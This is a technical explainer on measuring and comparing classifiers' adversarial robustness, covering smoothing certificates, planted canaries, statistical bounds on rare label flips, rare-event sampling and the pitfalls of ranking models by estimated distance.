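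Both numbers are correct. An evaluator who used 0.97 as a lower bound for the original classifier would wrongly conclude that a search that returned 0.37 had a bug. To check a search against a smoothing radius, the evaluator has to run it on the smoothed classifier.

### Predicting the radius with RRISE

Estimating p can take up to 100,000 passes through the original network per image. RRISE replaces them with one pass through a second network, which Park and colleagues train to predict how often each label would occur under noise.

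To correct for overconfident predictions, they compare the second network's top probability q with a sampled lower bound on the true probability for held-out inputs. They choose an offset δ large enough to cover most of the differences and use q − δ in place of p. If q = 0.90, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

On four image datasets, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified with RRISE was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from direct sampling with 10,000 passes. Including training, RRISE required less total computation than direct sampling after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

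The guarantee is weaker than a verifier's proof. Park and colleagues report their main results at 75% confidence, so up to a quarter of the probability bounds may be too high. That quarter is counted over all inputs, so if only half of them receive a positive radius, the errors could all fall in that half and make up to half of the reported radii unreliable. The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it does not cover adversarially perturbed images.

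RRISE can therefore replace sampling to certify many ordinary inputs to a smoothed classifier. It cannot validate a distance estimate for the original classifier, because even a perfect prediction of p would describe the smoothed classifier's boundary.

### Planting weak points in the training data

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, instead create inputs that should be easy to attack. They relabel a small share of the training images, choosing those that a first-order estimate places near the boundary and giving each the most plausible wrong label. They then train a network on the altered data. If the network has learned the wrong label for one of these images, called canaries, they search for a small perturbation that makes it predict the original label.

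They did this for CIFAR-10 networks with three kinds of robust training, replacing 1% of the labels. The attacks used an L∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training method | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries that learned the wrong label | Right label restored, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

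Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss serious weaknesses. Their canaries show that a network can have many fragile predictions while its overall robust accuracy hardly changes. But a wrong label that the network has memorised is likely to occupy only a small region surrounded by the right label's region, so a high attack success rate on canaries is unsurprising. Even when Jung and Szyller chose the images and wrong labels at random, the attack restored 52% of the learned canaries in the TRADES network, compared with a 39% success rate on ordinary images.

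Canaries are more useful for testing the search itself. If one search finds few flips near planted weak points where another finds many, its failure to find flips on ordinary images is not good evidence of robustness. However, canaries do not show how far a search overshoots, because their true distances are unknown. The shortest perturbation found that restores the right label is again only an upper bound on the distance.

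They can also expose a faulty certificate, since one flip inside a certified radius would disprove it. Jung and Szyller found no such flips for randomised smoothing or for a method based on interval bounds. Smoothing correctly gave the canaries, which are planted weak points, a much smaller average radius than ordinary images (0.061 versus 0.449). Planting canaries requires retraining, so the audit tests a training method and the tools used to evaluate it, but cannot measure distances in a network already in use.

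## What can be concluded when few searches find a flip

When most searches reach their cap without finding a flip, an evaluator has to compare models using the few inputs that flipped. Those are the inputs closest to the boundary, and averaging their distances can rank the models in the wrong order.

### How sparse flips reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator searches the same 200 inputs on two models, with the search radius capped at 1.0. Model A flips on 4 inputs, at a mean radius of 0.30. Model B flips on 40, at a mean radius of 0.60.

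| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius of the flips | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |
| Share of inputs that flip | 2% | 20% | A |
| Mean with the cap substituted | 0.986 | 0.92 | A |

The first row favours B because at least 36 inputs flip on B and not on A, and these count only in B's average.

The reversal can happen even when B has at least as many flips as A within every distance up to the cap. This is the case if A's four flips all lie at 0.30 and B's forty lie at 0.21, 0.23 and so on up to 0.99, which gives the means in the table. Within 0.30, for instance, B has five flips and A has four.

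The flip rate can also be misleading. If A's four flips were at 0.05 and B's forty at 0.95, A would still have the lower flip rate, but the capped means would be 0.981 for A and 0.990 for B. An evaluator who cares about perturbations up to 0.5 should then prefer B, since only A flips within that range. A's flip rate of 2% may also be low because the search missed flips, which can happen if, for example, A's gradients are uninformative.

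### How many flips separate two models

Two models with equal flip rates would almost never produce 4 flips on one and 40 on the other. Smaller counts are much less informative. Suppose model A flips on 1 of 200 inputs and model B on 3 of 200. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models had the same flip rate. Four flips divided at random between two groups of 200 searches split evenly 38% of the time and 3 to 1 or 4 to 0 the other 62%. The p-value is therefore 0.62, and the counts are no evidence of a difference.

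The 95% confidence intervals for the flip rates, 0.01% to 2.8% for A and 0.3% to 4.3% for B, overlap heavily. With 200 inputs per model, the p-value falls below 0.05 only for differences as large as 0 flips against 6, or 1 against 8. If the models' real flip rates were 0.5% and 1.5%, an evaluator would need more than 1,500 inputs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Fisher's test assumes two separate samples of inputs. When both models see the same inputs, a paired test is more suitable, and it uses only the inputs that flip on one model but not the other. If the one flip on A and the three on B are on four different inputs, the p-value is the probability that four fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 3 to 1, which is 0.625. A higher cap or a stronger search would produce more flips from the same inputs, often with less work than collecting new ones.

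### What zero flips establish

If each of n independent trials flips with probability p, the chance of no flips at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 200 trials find no flip, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability that a single trial finds one, is 1.5%. If p were any larger, 200 trials without a flip would happen less than 5% of the time.

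When the trials are searches on randomly chosen inputs, p is the share of all such inputs on which this search would find a flip within its cap. The share whose true distance lies within the cap can be higher, because the search can miss flips. The bound on p also depends heavily on the number of searches. A model with no flips in 1,000 searches gets a bound of 0.3%, and one with no flips in 200 gets 1.5%, even if the two are equally robust. If the search finds an existing flip only one time in five, the 1.5% bound on p becomes a 7.5% bound on the share of inputs whose true distance lies within the cap.

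*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) builds a benchmark for models that answer questions about images by randomly changing each image and recording whether the answer changes. It searches for a pair of changed images, one that flips the answer and one that does not, and stops after 15 draws without a flip. Fifteen such draws only bound the flip probability at 18%. If 5% of the random changes to an image flip the answer, the search would still abandon that image in 46% of cases. The stopping rule saves computing time, but it does not show that the answers for abandoned images are stable.

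### Rays from one input are not independent tests of a model

If a sweep of 200 rays drawn independently at random from one image finds no flip, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of directions from that image would show one in the same sweep. The nearest boundary may still be close, because random rays seldom point towards it.

Rays from the same input are not independent tests of the model, since they all start at the same distance from the boundary. Suppose every ray from 10% of inputs finds a flip, and no ray from any other input does. An evaluator who tests 10 rays from each of 20 randomly chosen inputs has a 12% chance of seeing no flip in all 200 rays. If the 200 rays came from 200 randomly chosen inputs, that chance would be less than one in a billion.

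A safer calculation counts each input once, according to whether any of its rays flipped. Suppose 198 random perturbations produce no flip. If they are independent, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is 1.5%. If they come from only 15 inputs, counting each input once gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. This bound applies to the share of inputs that would show any flip in the same test. The average flip rate per perturbation can't exceed that share, so the bound holds for it too. It may be far too cautious for that rate, however, if the outcomes within each input are nearly independent.

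Results at several distances along one ray are even more closely related. With a linear classifier, a ray that keeps its label at 1.0 also keeps it at 0.5, so testing at 0.5 as well adds no information.

### Why resampling fails for a minimum

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples of the original size from the observed values, with replacement, and measuring how much a statistic varies between them. This works reasonably well for averages, but not for the smallest radius over many rays. A resample can contain only radii that the search has already found, so its minimum is never below the observed one.

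For a large number of rays, 63% of resamples include the shortest ray, so their minimum equals the observed minimum. The middle 95% of resampled minima run only from the shortest radius to about the fourth shortest. In the earlier example of 1,000 random rays for a CIFAR-10 image, with a true distance of 0.25, these radii would be about 4.3 and 5.2. The interval is narrow, but even its lower end is about 17 times the true distance.

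The bootstrap also gives no useful upper bound when no search finds a flip. Every resample of 200 searches without a flip contains no flips, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, whereas the binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 1.5%.

Resampling is more useful for the capped mean over many inputs. The evaluator should resample whole inputs, keeping each input's rays together. The resulting interval reflects how much the mean would vary with a different sample of inputs, but it does not account for the search's tendency to overshoot.

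### Few flips and clustered tests in a language model

Du and Ma (2026) encountered most of these problems in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, a study of language models that generate text by gradually removing noise from a sequence of vectors. A decoder then converts each vector into a token, which is a word or part of a word, so the decoder is a classifier whose input is the sequence of vectors and whose labels are tokens.

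Du and Ma wanted to know whether the first-order estimate of the distance predicts which perturbations change a token. They tested 11 versions of one decoder, perturbing the vectors along a random direction and along a gradient direction chosen to reach the boundary quickly. They used four sizes, measured relative to the norm of the vector sequence. Adding up the counts they list for the 11 versions gives these totals, out of 624 perturbations in each cell:

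| Relative size | Flips along gradients | Flips along random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 406 (65%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| 0.05 | 566 (91%) | 9 (1.4%) |
| 0.20 | 601 (96%) | 43 (6.9%) |
| 0.50 | 620 (99%) | 89 (14%) |

A tester who tried only random directions at the smallest size would have seen one flip and might have concluded that the decoder was very stable.

#### Missing flips and missing non-flips

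To judge the first-order estimate, Du and Ma used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-flip. The AUROC is undefined without at least one of each. For five of the 11 versions, no random perturbation caused a flip, and for two versions every gradient perturbation did, so the AUROC was undefined in 7 of 22 cases. When they separated the four sizes, it was undefined in 47 of 88. They left these cases blank and did not adjust the sizes afterwards to obtain a score.

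Some of the defined scores are based on very few flips. One version's AUROC of 0.995 along random directions, for example, comes from a single flip among 192 perturbations.

#### How the clustering shows

The 192 perturbations for each retrained version came from only eight text sequences, so Du and Ma used a bootstrap that resamples whole sequences. Because AUROC is undefined for a resample with no flips, the number of resamples with a defined AUROC indicates how many sequences contained flips. If all the flips are in one sequence, a resample misses it with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34%, so about 1,313 of 2,000 resamples should have a defined AUROC. If the flips are in two sequences, about 1,800 should.

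Two versions had three flips each along random directions, with defined counts of 1,320 and 1,304. In each version, all three flips almost certainly came from the same sequence, so as evidence about new text they are closer to one observation than to three.

The clustering also weakens the result for the five versions without any random flips. The upper bound on their flip rate is 1.5% if their 192 perturbations are treated as independent, but 31% if only the eight sequences are.

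#### Flips below the estimated distance

Of the gradient perturbations, 198 were smaller than the first-order estimate of the distance, and 27 of those changed the token, so the estimate is not a certified lower bound. The curvature of the boundary may be one cause. Another may be that Du and Ma compared the winning token with only two others, so a third could overtake it at a shorter distance.

One flip would have been enough to show that the estimate is not a certificate, so that conclusion does not depend on clustering or sample size. Both matter, however, when interpreting the ratio 27/198 (14%). The 198 perturbations are related, follow directions chosen to cause flips, and exclude all larger ones, so Du and Ma warn against reading the ratio as a general failure rate.

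The estimate was still useful for ranking. Along gradients, the ratio of a perturbation's size to the estimated distance had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00 in the nine versions where it was defined, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the score gap alone. Much of this advantage came from including the perturbation's size. The AUROC was only 0.004 to 0.075 higher than for the ratio of size to score gap, and four of the nine confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

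### Binomial bounds at several radii

To see how the share of flipping directions may grow with distance, an evaluator can compute an upper bound on it at each of several radii. If none of 200 random directions flips at one radius chosen in advance, the 95% bound is 1.5%. For bounds at 20 radii to hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction divides the 5% error rate by 20, leaving 0.25% for each bound, and the bound after zero flips rises to 3.0%.

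Testing the radii from smallest to largest avoids this correction. The evaluator stops at the first radius with a flip and keeps the 1.5% bound for all smaller radii tested. One of those bounds can be wrong only if the 200 directions showed no flip at the first radius where the true share of flipping directions exceeds 1.5%, which happens less than 5% of the time. This holds even if the evaluator reuses the same directions at every radius.

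The method also suits regions in the space of a network's weights. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies large convex regions around a trained network's weights within which its outputs on a fixed dataset stay the same or change very little. In one small network, the weights could move about 300 times as far along directions inside such a region as along general directions before the outputs changed noticeably. The paper's definition covers every point in the region, whereas a binomial bound from sampled directions could not rule out larger output changes along a small share of directions.

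An input can be close to the decision boundary even when the network's weights lie in a large flat region. Suppose the two-feature classifier has a third feature x₃ that is 0 for every input in the dataset, so that its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + w₃x₃ − 12. Changing w₃ has no effect on any output for the dataset, so the network is flat in that direction. Lanzillotta and Hofmann prove that weight changes of this kind, however large, leave the outputs on the dataset unchanged. But raising w₃ from 0 to 100 reduces the L2 distance from (1, 1, 0) to the boundary from 1 to 0.05, because an input perturbation can change x₃.

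### A small flip probability is not a large distance

Even an exact flip probability does not determine the true distance. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* demonstrates this with a boundary shaped like a right angle. The classifier returns label 1 if both features exceed their thresholds, and label 0 otherwise. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 affects both features. Three inputs at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from the boundary then have very different flip probabilities:

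| Position of the input | Calculation | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1, at distance 1 from both edges | 1 − Φ(2)² | 4.5% |
| Label 1, at distance 1 from one edge and far from the other | 1 − Φ(2) | 2.3% |
| Label 0, diagonally outside the corner | Φ(−1.41)² | 0.6% |

Noise in either feature can change the first input's label, but the third input's label changes only if both features rise by at least 0.71 at the same time.

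The difference is much larger with more features. Suppose label 1 requires 100 features to exceed their thresholds. An input that exceeds each threshold by 1 is at distance 1 from the boundary, and the noise changes its label 90% of the time. An input that falls short of every threshold by 0.1 is also at distance 1, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, but the noise changes its label with probability about 10⁻³⁸. No feasible number of random samples would find a flip for the second input, while a search along the right direction would find one at distance 1.

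#### Radii that permit a few flips

Some measures express a flip probability as a radius, which is easy to confuse with the distance to the nearest boundary. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) define such a radius as the largest at which the share of misclassified points in the ball stays below a chosen level ε. They argue that regions with no flips are often too small to cover ordinary disturbances, such as a raindrop on a camera.

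This radius can be much larger than the true distance. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a flat boundary at L2 distance 0.25 from a CIFAR-10 image gives a radius of about 6.0 for ε = 1%, which is 24 times the true distance.

To decide whether a given radius qualifies, Huang and colleagues draw N random points from the ball and accept it if the share that keeps the correct label exceeds 1 − ε by a safety margin. The margin controls the chance of accepting a ball that contains too many flips. For an error rate of 5%, it should be

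1.645 · √(ε(1 − ε)/N).

With ε = 1% and N = 10,000, this means accepting the ball if at most 83 points flip. The formula printed in the paper has ε(1 − ε)/√N where it should have √(ε(1 − ε))/√N, which makes the margin ten times too small in this case. An evaluator who used the printed formula would accept a ball in which exactly 1% of points flip about 43% of the time.

### Sampling rare flips

Simple random sampling is enough to estimate the probability of common flips. The standard error of an estimated flip probability p from N samples is √(p(1 − p)/N), regardless of the number of features. With p = 2% and N = 10,000, it is 0.14 percentage points whether there are 2 features or 3,072. For a known noise distribution, sampling is difficult when flips are rare, whatever the dimension, although *Testing robustness of predictions* warns that sampling is bound to fail in high dimension.

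An evaluator needs about 3 million samples without a flip to show that the flip probability is below one in a million. In the two-feature example, noise with σ = 0.2 changes the label of (1, 1) with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so an evaluator would need about 10 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip.

Multi-level splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, the first formal study of flip probabilities in 2019 already used it. It can use the gap between the original label's score and the best rival's as a measure of progress:

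1. Draw random perturbations from the noise distribution and measure the score gap for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest gaps, and use the largest gap among them as a threshold.
3. Copy the kept perturbations and move the copies with small random steps that preserve the noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes the gap back above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the perturbations flip the label. Multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share that flips at the end.

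In the example, the gap starts at 5, and the noise changes it by an amount with a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds are close to 3.72, 2.67, 1.91, 1.28, 0.74 and 0.25. Each keeps a tenth of the previous group, and 29% of the last group flips, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With 1,000 perturbations at each of the seven stages, the relative error would be about 24% if the perturbations within each stage were independent. In practice the error is larger because the copies resemble one another. The moves in step 3 also require additional queries. More than 99% of the time, simple sampling with 7,000 perturbations would find no flip.

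The method needs scores but not gradients. It can miss a small region with another label if the score gap is large all around that region, because step 2 discards the nearby perturbations before any of them reaches it.

### When a probability is the better measure

The true distance is the right measure when someone may choose the perturbation deliberately, since one bad direction is enough to flip the decision. Wang and colleagues recommend a flip probability for random disturbances such as sensor noise, and for unsophisticated attackers who try random changes. A flip probability also suits systems that have to keep failures below an acceptable rate but do not need to rule them out.

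*Testing robustness of predictions* examined a network that predicts fog at Graz airport in Austria. It used ten alternative estimates of the weather for each hour to get a realistic picture of the errors in the network's ten input variables. The probability that these errors would change the label was close to zero for most predictions, and it was not above 50% for any of them. Distances alone could not have shown this, because they contain no information about the size and direction of the likely errors.

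The noise distribution is often unknown, and the estimated robustness can depend heavily on which one is assumed. The two-feature classifier's boundary is at distance 1 from (1, 1), so worst-case robustness is 0 if perturbations can have an L2 norm of up to 1.2. If the perturbation is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted disc, the label stays the same 96% of the time. If a faulty sensor can only raise the two features, the perturbation lies in one quarter of the disc, and the label stays the same only 84% of the time.

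Wang and colleagues propose taking the lowest such probability over a set of plausible noise distributions. The result lies between worst-case robustness and the probability for any single distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the result equals worst-case robustness. The measure is therefore informative only if there are good reasons to exclude some distributions.

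The program searches for the worst distribution by adjusting a mixture of Gaussians to cause as many label flips as possible. If it doesn't find that distribution, it overstates how often the label stays the same in the worst case.

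## Ranking models by estimated distance

A ranking of models can be wrong even when nearly every search finds a change in the predicted label. The models' robustness curves may cross, the search may overestimate the distance more for one model than for another, and the order may depend on the norm used to measure distance.

### Curves that cross

Risse and colleagues used PGD to estimate the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks that share an architecture but differ in their robust training. The columns give three L∞ distances:

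| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network ranked first of the four at a distance of 1/255 and last at 8/255. It was last by only one percentage point, which errors in PGD could easily explain. But it went from 5 points ahead of the network trained on a provable bound to 19 points behind it. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly use distances in this range, and 12 of the 22 recent conference papers that Risse and colleagues checked reported only one distance.

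Two curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of distances with no distance in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution for which the first classifier is more robust at every distance on the first list and the second is more robust at every distance on the second list. Their proof places inputs so that, as the distance increases from a value on one list to the next value on the other, enough additional inputs fall within that distance of the leading classifier's boundary to put the other classifier ahead.

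Training can also favour one distance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a network trained to resist L∞ perturbations of 0.1 had a curve that bent at about 0.1, so ranking models at exactly that distance would make such a network look better than it is.

### Norms that disagree

Suppose the input is (0, 0). Model A changes its label when x₁ reaches 1, and model B changes its label when x₁ + x₂ reaches 1.7. In L2, the distances are 1 for A and 1.7/√2 ≈ 1.20 for B, so B is more robust. In L∞, they are 1 for A and 0.85 for B, so A is more robust. These distances are exact, so a better search would not change either ranking.

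Risse and colleagues construct two linear classifiers whose robustness curves cross in L2 but not in L∞. So curves that don't cross in one norm may still cross in another.

### Unequal overshoot

Suppose a search overshoots by 10% on model A and by 60% on model B:

| Input | True distance, A | True distance, B | Distance found, A | Distance found, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
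| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Model A's true distance to the boundary is 1.25 times model B's on every input, but the search overshoots by 10% on A and 60% on B, so it ranks B as more robust on every input. The order reverses because the ratio of the overshoot factors, 1.6/1.1 = 1.45, is larger than the ratio of the true distances. If the search overshot by 60% on both models, the order would be right. Testing more inputs would only make the wrong order look more certain.

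Marro and Lombardi (2023) point out in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that a search that always overestimates the distance by 10% is almost as useful as an exact one, because an evaluator can correct for the error. To see how constant the error is in practice, they ran seven attacks on 18 small networks, kept the shortest distance for each image, and compared it with the exact L∞ distance from the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

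The estimated average distance was 1.5% to 8.8% too long on the nine MNIST networks and 0.3% to 4.4% too long on the nine CIFAR-10 networks. For all six architectures, the error was larger after adversarial training than after standard training, so comparing the two would make adversarial training look slightly better than it is. Errors of this size could change the order of two networks only if their true average distances were close, which for the MNIST networks means differing by less than about 7%.

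Single attacks were less reliable than the pool. One attack that uses gradients to follow the boundary overestimated the distance by an average of 19% on MNIST and 509% on CIFAR-10, and its error varied widely between the CIFAR-10 networks.

The pool's errors may also be larger on bigger networks or on the images that Marro and Lombardi left out. Their networks had at most about 80,000 weights, and they excluded images for which the verifier did not find the exact distance. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, that was over 40% of the images, whether the network had standard or adversarial training.

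### When two upper bounds disagree

Two attacks can lead to opposite conclusions even when both give valid upper bounds on the distance. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2021) compares one model's robustness across groups of inputs, such as photographs of people of different races. For each group, it measures the area under the robustness curve and compares it with the area for all other inputs. The sign of the difference shows whether the group is more or less robust than the rest.

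They first tested two attacks on linear models, for which they could compute exact distances. DeepFool and the weighted-sum attack each gave the right sign for 125 of 151 groups. DeepFool's 26 errors are surprising, because it should be almost exact on a linear classifier. Limits on pixel values or details of the implementation may have contributed.

On five kinds of convolutional network, the two attacks disagreed about the sign in 47 of 755 comparisons (6%). They may still have made the same mistake in some of the other 708, since on the linear models each attack was wrong for 17% of the groups.

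### The *Adversarial Frontiers* study

Scionis and colleagues tried to rely less on a single distance and to reduce search error. They tested 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images for each defence and norm. The norms were L1, L2, L∞ and L0, which counts the changed coordinates.

Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, including DDN, FMN and a version of APGD that they adapted from its usual fixed radius. They added nine runs per attack aimed at particular wrong labels and, for attacks that supported them, five random restarts. They took the shortest distance found by any run for each image and called these distances the attack frontier.

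Running the whole pool of attacks takes too many queries for routine use, so they built ensembles of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13. AttackBench's optimality score, measured against the attack frontier, differed by less than 0.4 percentage points on average between the two groups, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new defences.

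#### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the standard test behind RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. It runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, then a random search called Square, all at one fixed distance. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten distances per model and joined the results with straight lines to compare it with the ensembles over whole curves.

The table shows how often the 12,000-query ensemble matched or outperformed AutoAttack on the 13 new defences. The last column shows the ensemble's average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack's at the reference distance. A lower value means a stronger search.

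| Norm | Whole curve | Reference distance | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

At the L∞ reference distance, AutoAttack was a stronger search than the ensembles for eight of the 13 defences, by up to 0.9 points, and used at most 6,691 queries. This is not surprising, since AutoAttack searches at only one distance, while the ensembles were chosen for their performance over whole curves.

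The ensemble's lead when measured over whole L∞ curves is also narrow, with scores differing by less than one point for every new defence. Joining points with straight lines may have contributed to this lead. Where a robustness curve flattens out as it falls, the lines lie above the curve and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

Unequal search error also affects comparisons of large networks. For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack estimated robust accuracies of 71.1% and 70.9% for two networks trained against L∞ perturbations, and 70.3% for one trained against L2 perturbations. The ensemble estimated 70.3%, 70.1% and 70.4%, which moves the third network from last to first. The ensemble's estimates differ by at most three images in 1,000, so the order of the three networks should count as undecided.

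#### How ranks move with the permitted size

Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten distances. In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks. In L∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two ranks.

These numbers may exaggerate the instability. At large distances, most models have a robust accuracy near zero, so a few images can move a model several places. Scionis and colleagues also observed only one pair of defences in L∞ that reversed order beyond the reference distance.

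### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a distance, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest distance that the ensemble found on any of the models. These distances define the curve of an imaginary best model, which they call the defence frontier. A model's index is

DOI = (area under the model's robustness curve) / (area under the defence frontier).

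Because the area under a robustness curve is the average distance, the DOI divides a model's average distance by the average of the best distances. Here is an example with three images, all classified correctly:

| Model | Distances | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | DOI among A and B | DOI among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 67% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
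| C | 0.1, 2.0, 0.1 | 33% | not included | 0.65 |

Adding model C lowers the scores of A and B, but A stays ahead of B. The set of models compared affects only the number by which the index divides every average, so it can't change the order of any two models. Their order can change with the choice of attacks, which affects the distances.

#### Crossings inside one score

In the example, the DOI ranks C first and B last, while robust accuracy at 0.3 gives the opposite order. Model C ranks first on the DOI because one image is very far from the decision boundary. An area score can hide the crossings it was meant to address.

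This also happens with real defences. At an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ perturbations has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together. Their curves cross beyond 0.5, and the second network has a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% compared with 59.5%. For an evaluator concerned with perturbations up to 0.5, the first network is the better choice. Averaging the distances with a cap of 0.5 would count only the part of the curve up to that distance.

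No single norm gives a general ranking either. The defence with the highest DOI in L∞ on CIFAR-10 came 16th of 20 in L2, and a network trained against L1 perturbations came third in L2 but 16th in L∞.

#### Stability across query budgets

The DOI ranked the models in the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. In one of the other two, L0 on CIFAR-10, one network's DOI fell from 60.3% to 56.8% as the budget grew, while another's rose from 59.8% to 63.4% and overtook it. A model's index can rise with more queries even though its estimated distances can only shrink, because the defence frontier shrinks too.

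A stable order can still be wrong, because the three ensembles share many runs and therefore share errors. All the attacks also use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool cannot faithfully evaluate defences that make gradients uninformative. Such a defence would get too high an index, and it could also lower the indices of all the other models by raising the frontier.

### Rejecting a candidate early

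Scionis and colleagues also describe how to reject a weak model without using the full query budget. Suppose an established model has had 12,000 queries per image and a new candidate has had 4,000. Continuing the same search can lower the candidate's robustness curve but cannot raise it. If that curve is already below the established model's, the evaluator can stop without running the remaining 8,000 queries per image.

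The rule works in only one direction. If the candidate's curve is above the established model's after 4,000 queries, it may still fall below it later, so the evaluator has to continue the search to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

A rejection can also be wrong, because it compares two estimates and the established model's curve may be too high. In the example of unequal overshoot, suppose B is the established model and A is the candidate. A's estimated distances are shorter on every input, so the rule rejects A, although A is more robust. To be sure that the candidate's true curve is lower, the evaluator would need a certified lower bound on the established model's curve that lies above the candidate's estimated curve.

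In the study's example, the gap between the two models is wide enough that their ranking is unlikely to be wrong. At an L∞ distance of 8/255, the candidate had a robust accuracy of 36.0% after 4,000 queries, compared with 66.7% for the established model after 12,000. The established model's estimated average distance was nearly twice the candidate's, so the search would have to overestimate the established model's distance by almost a factor of two to put the averages in the wrong order.

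### A procedure for comparing models

A fair comparison can proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the norm, the cap and the range of distances that matter for the application.
2. Search the same inputs on every model. If a model misclassifies an input, give that input a distance of 0 for that model instead of leaving it out.
3. Spend the same tuning effort on every model, with the same attacks, the same number of settings to try and the same query budget. Include a label-only search, and keep the shortest flip for each input.
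4. Plot the robustness curves. If they cross within the chosen range, report which model leads in each part of it.
5. For each pair of models, compute the difference on every input and a confidence interval for the average difference.
6. Turn the settled comparisons into an interval for each model's rank.
7. Check whether unequal search error could reverse each result. If it could, report that pair as undecided.

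Equal tuning effort can lead to different settings for different networks, because a setting that suits one network may fail on another. FAB's standard settings, for example, failed on the MNIST network in the comparison by Pintor and colleagues.

#### Why to pair the inputs

Suppose two models have robust accuracies of 57% and 55% at a given distance on the same 1,000 inputs, and their results differ on only 60 inputs. The first model is robust on 40 of these and the second on the other 20. If the evaluator treats the results as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points. If the evaluator pairs the results by input, the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, which is enough to rank the first model higher at that distance, apart from search error.

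*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models statistically unresolved when an interval for their difference contains zero. This does not show that the models are equally robust.

#### Intervals for ranks

With M models, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models shown to be better, and its worst possible rank is M minus the number shown to be worse. Suppose there are four models, and the data show only that A beats C and D and that B beats D. Then A ranks 1st or 2nd, B 1st to 3rd, C 2nd to 4th, and D 3rd or 4th.

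The confidence level has to apply to all the comparisons together. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that individual 95% confidence intervals may no longer be reliable for a model chosen after seeing the ranking. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a few false differences are likely without a correction.

Checking the results repeatedly while adding inputs causes further errors. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times during the evaluation. Standard rank intervals with a nominal 5% error rate were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

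Their own method did so in only 1.6% of runs. For each pair of models, it tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that one model will score higher than the other on the next input. If that model is not better, the winnings are unlikely ever to become large. The method rules out an ordering of the models when the average winnings from bets that contradict it are large enough, and reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

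The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so an evaluator could clip each distance at the cap and divide it by the cap. The inputs must arrive in random order, and the search settings must stay fixed. The guarantee does not cover searching old inputs again with more queries, because that changes their scores.

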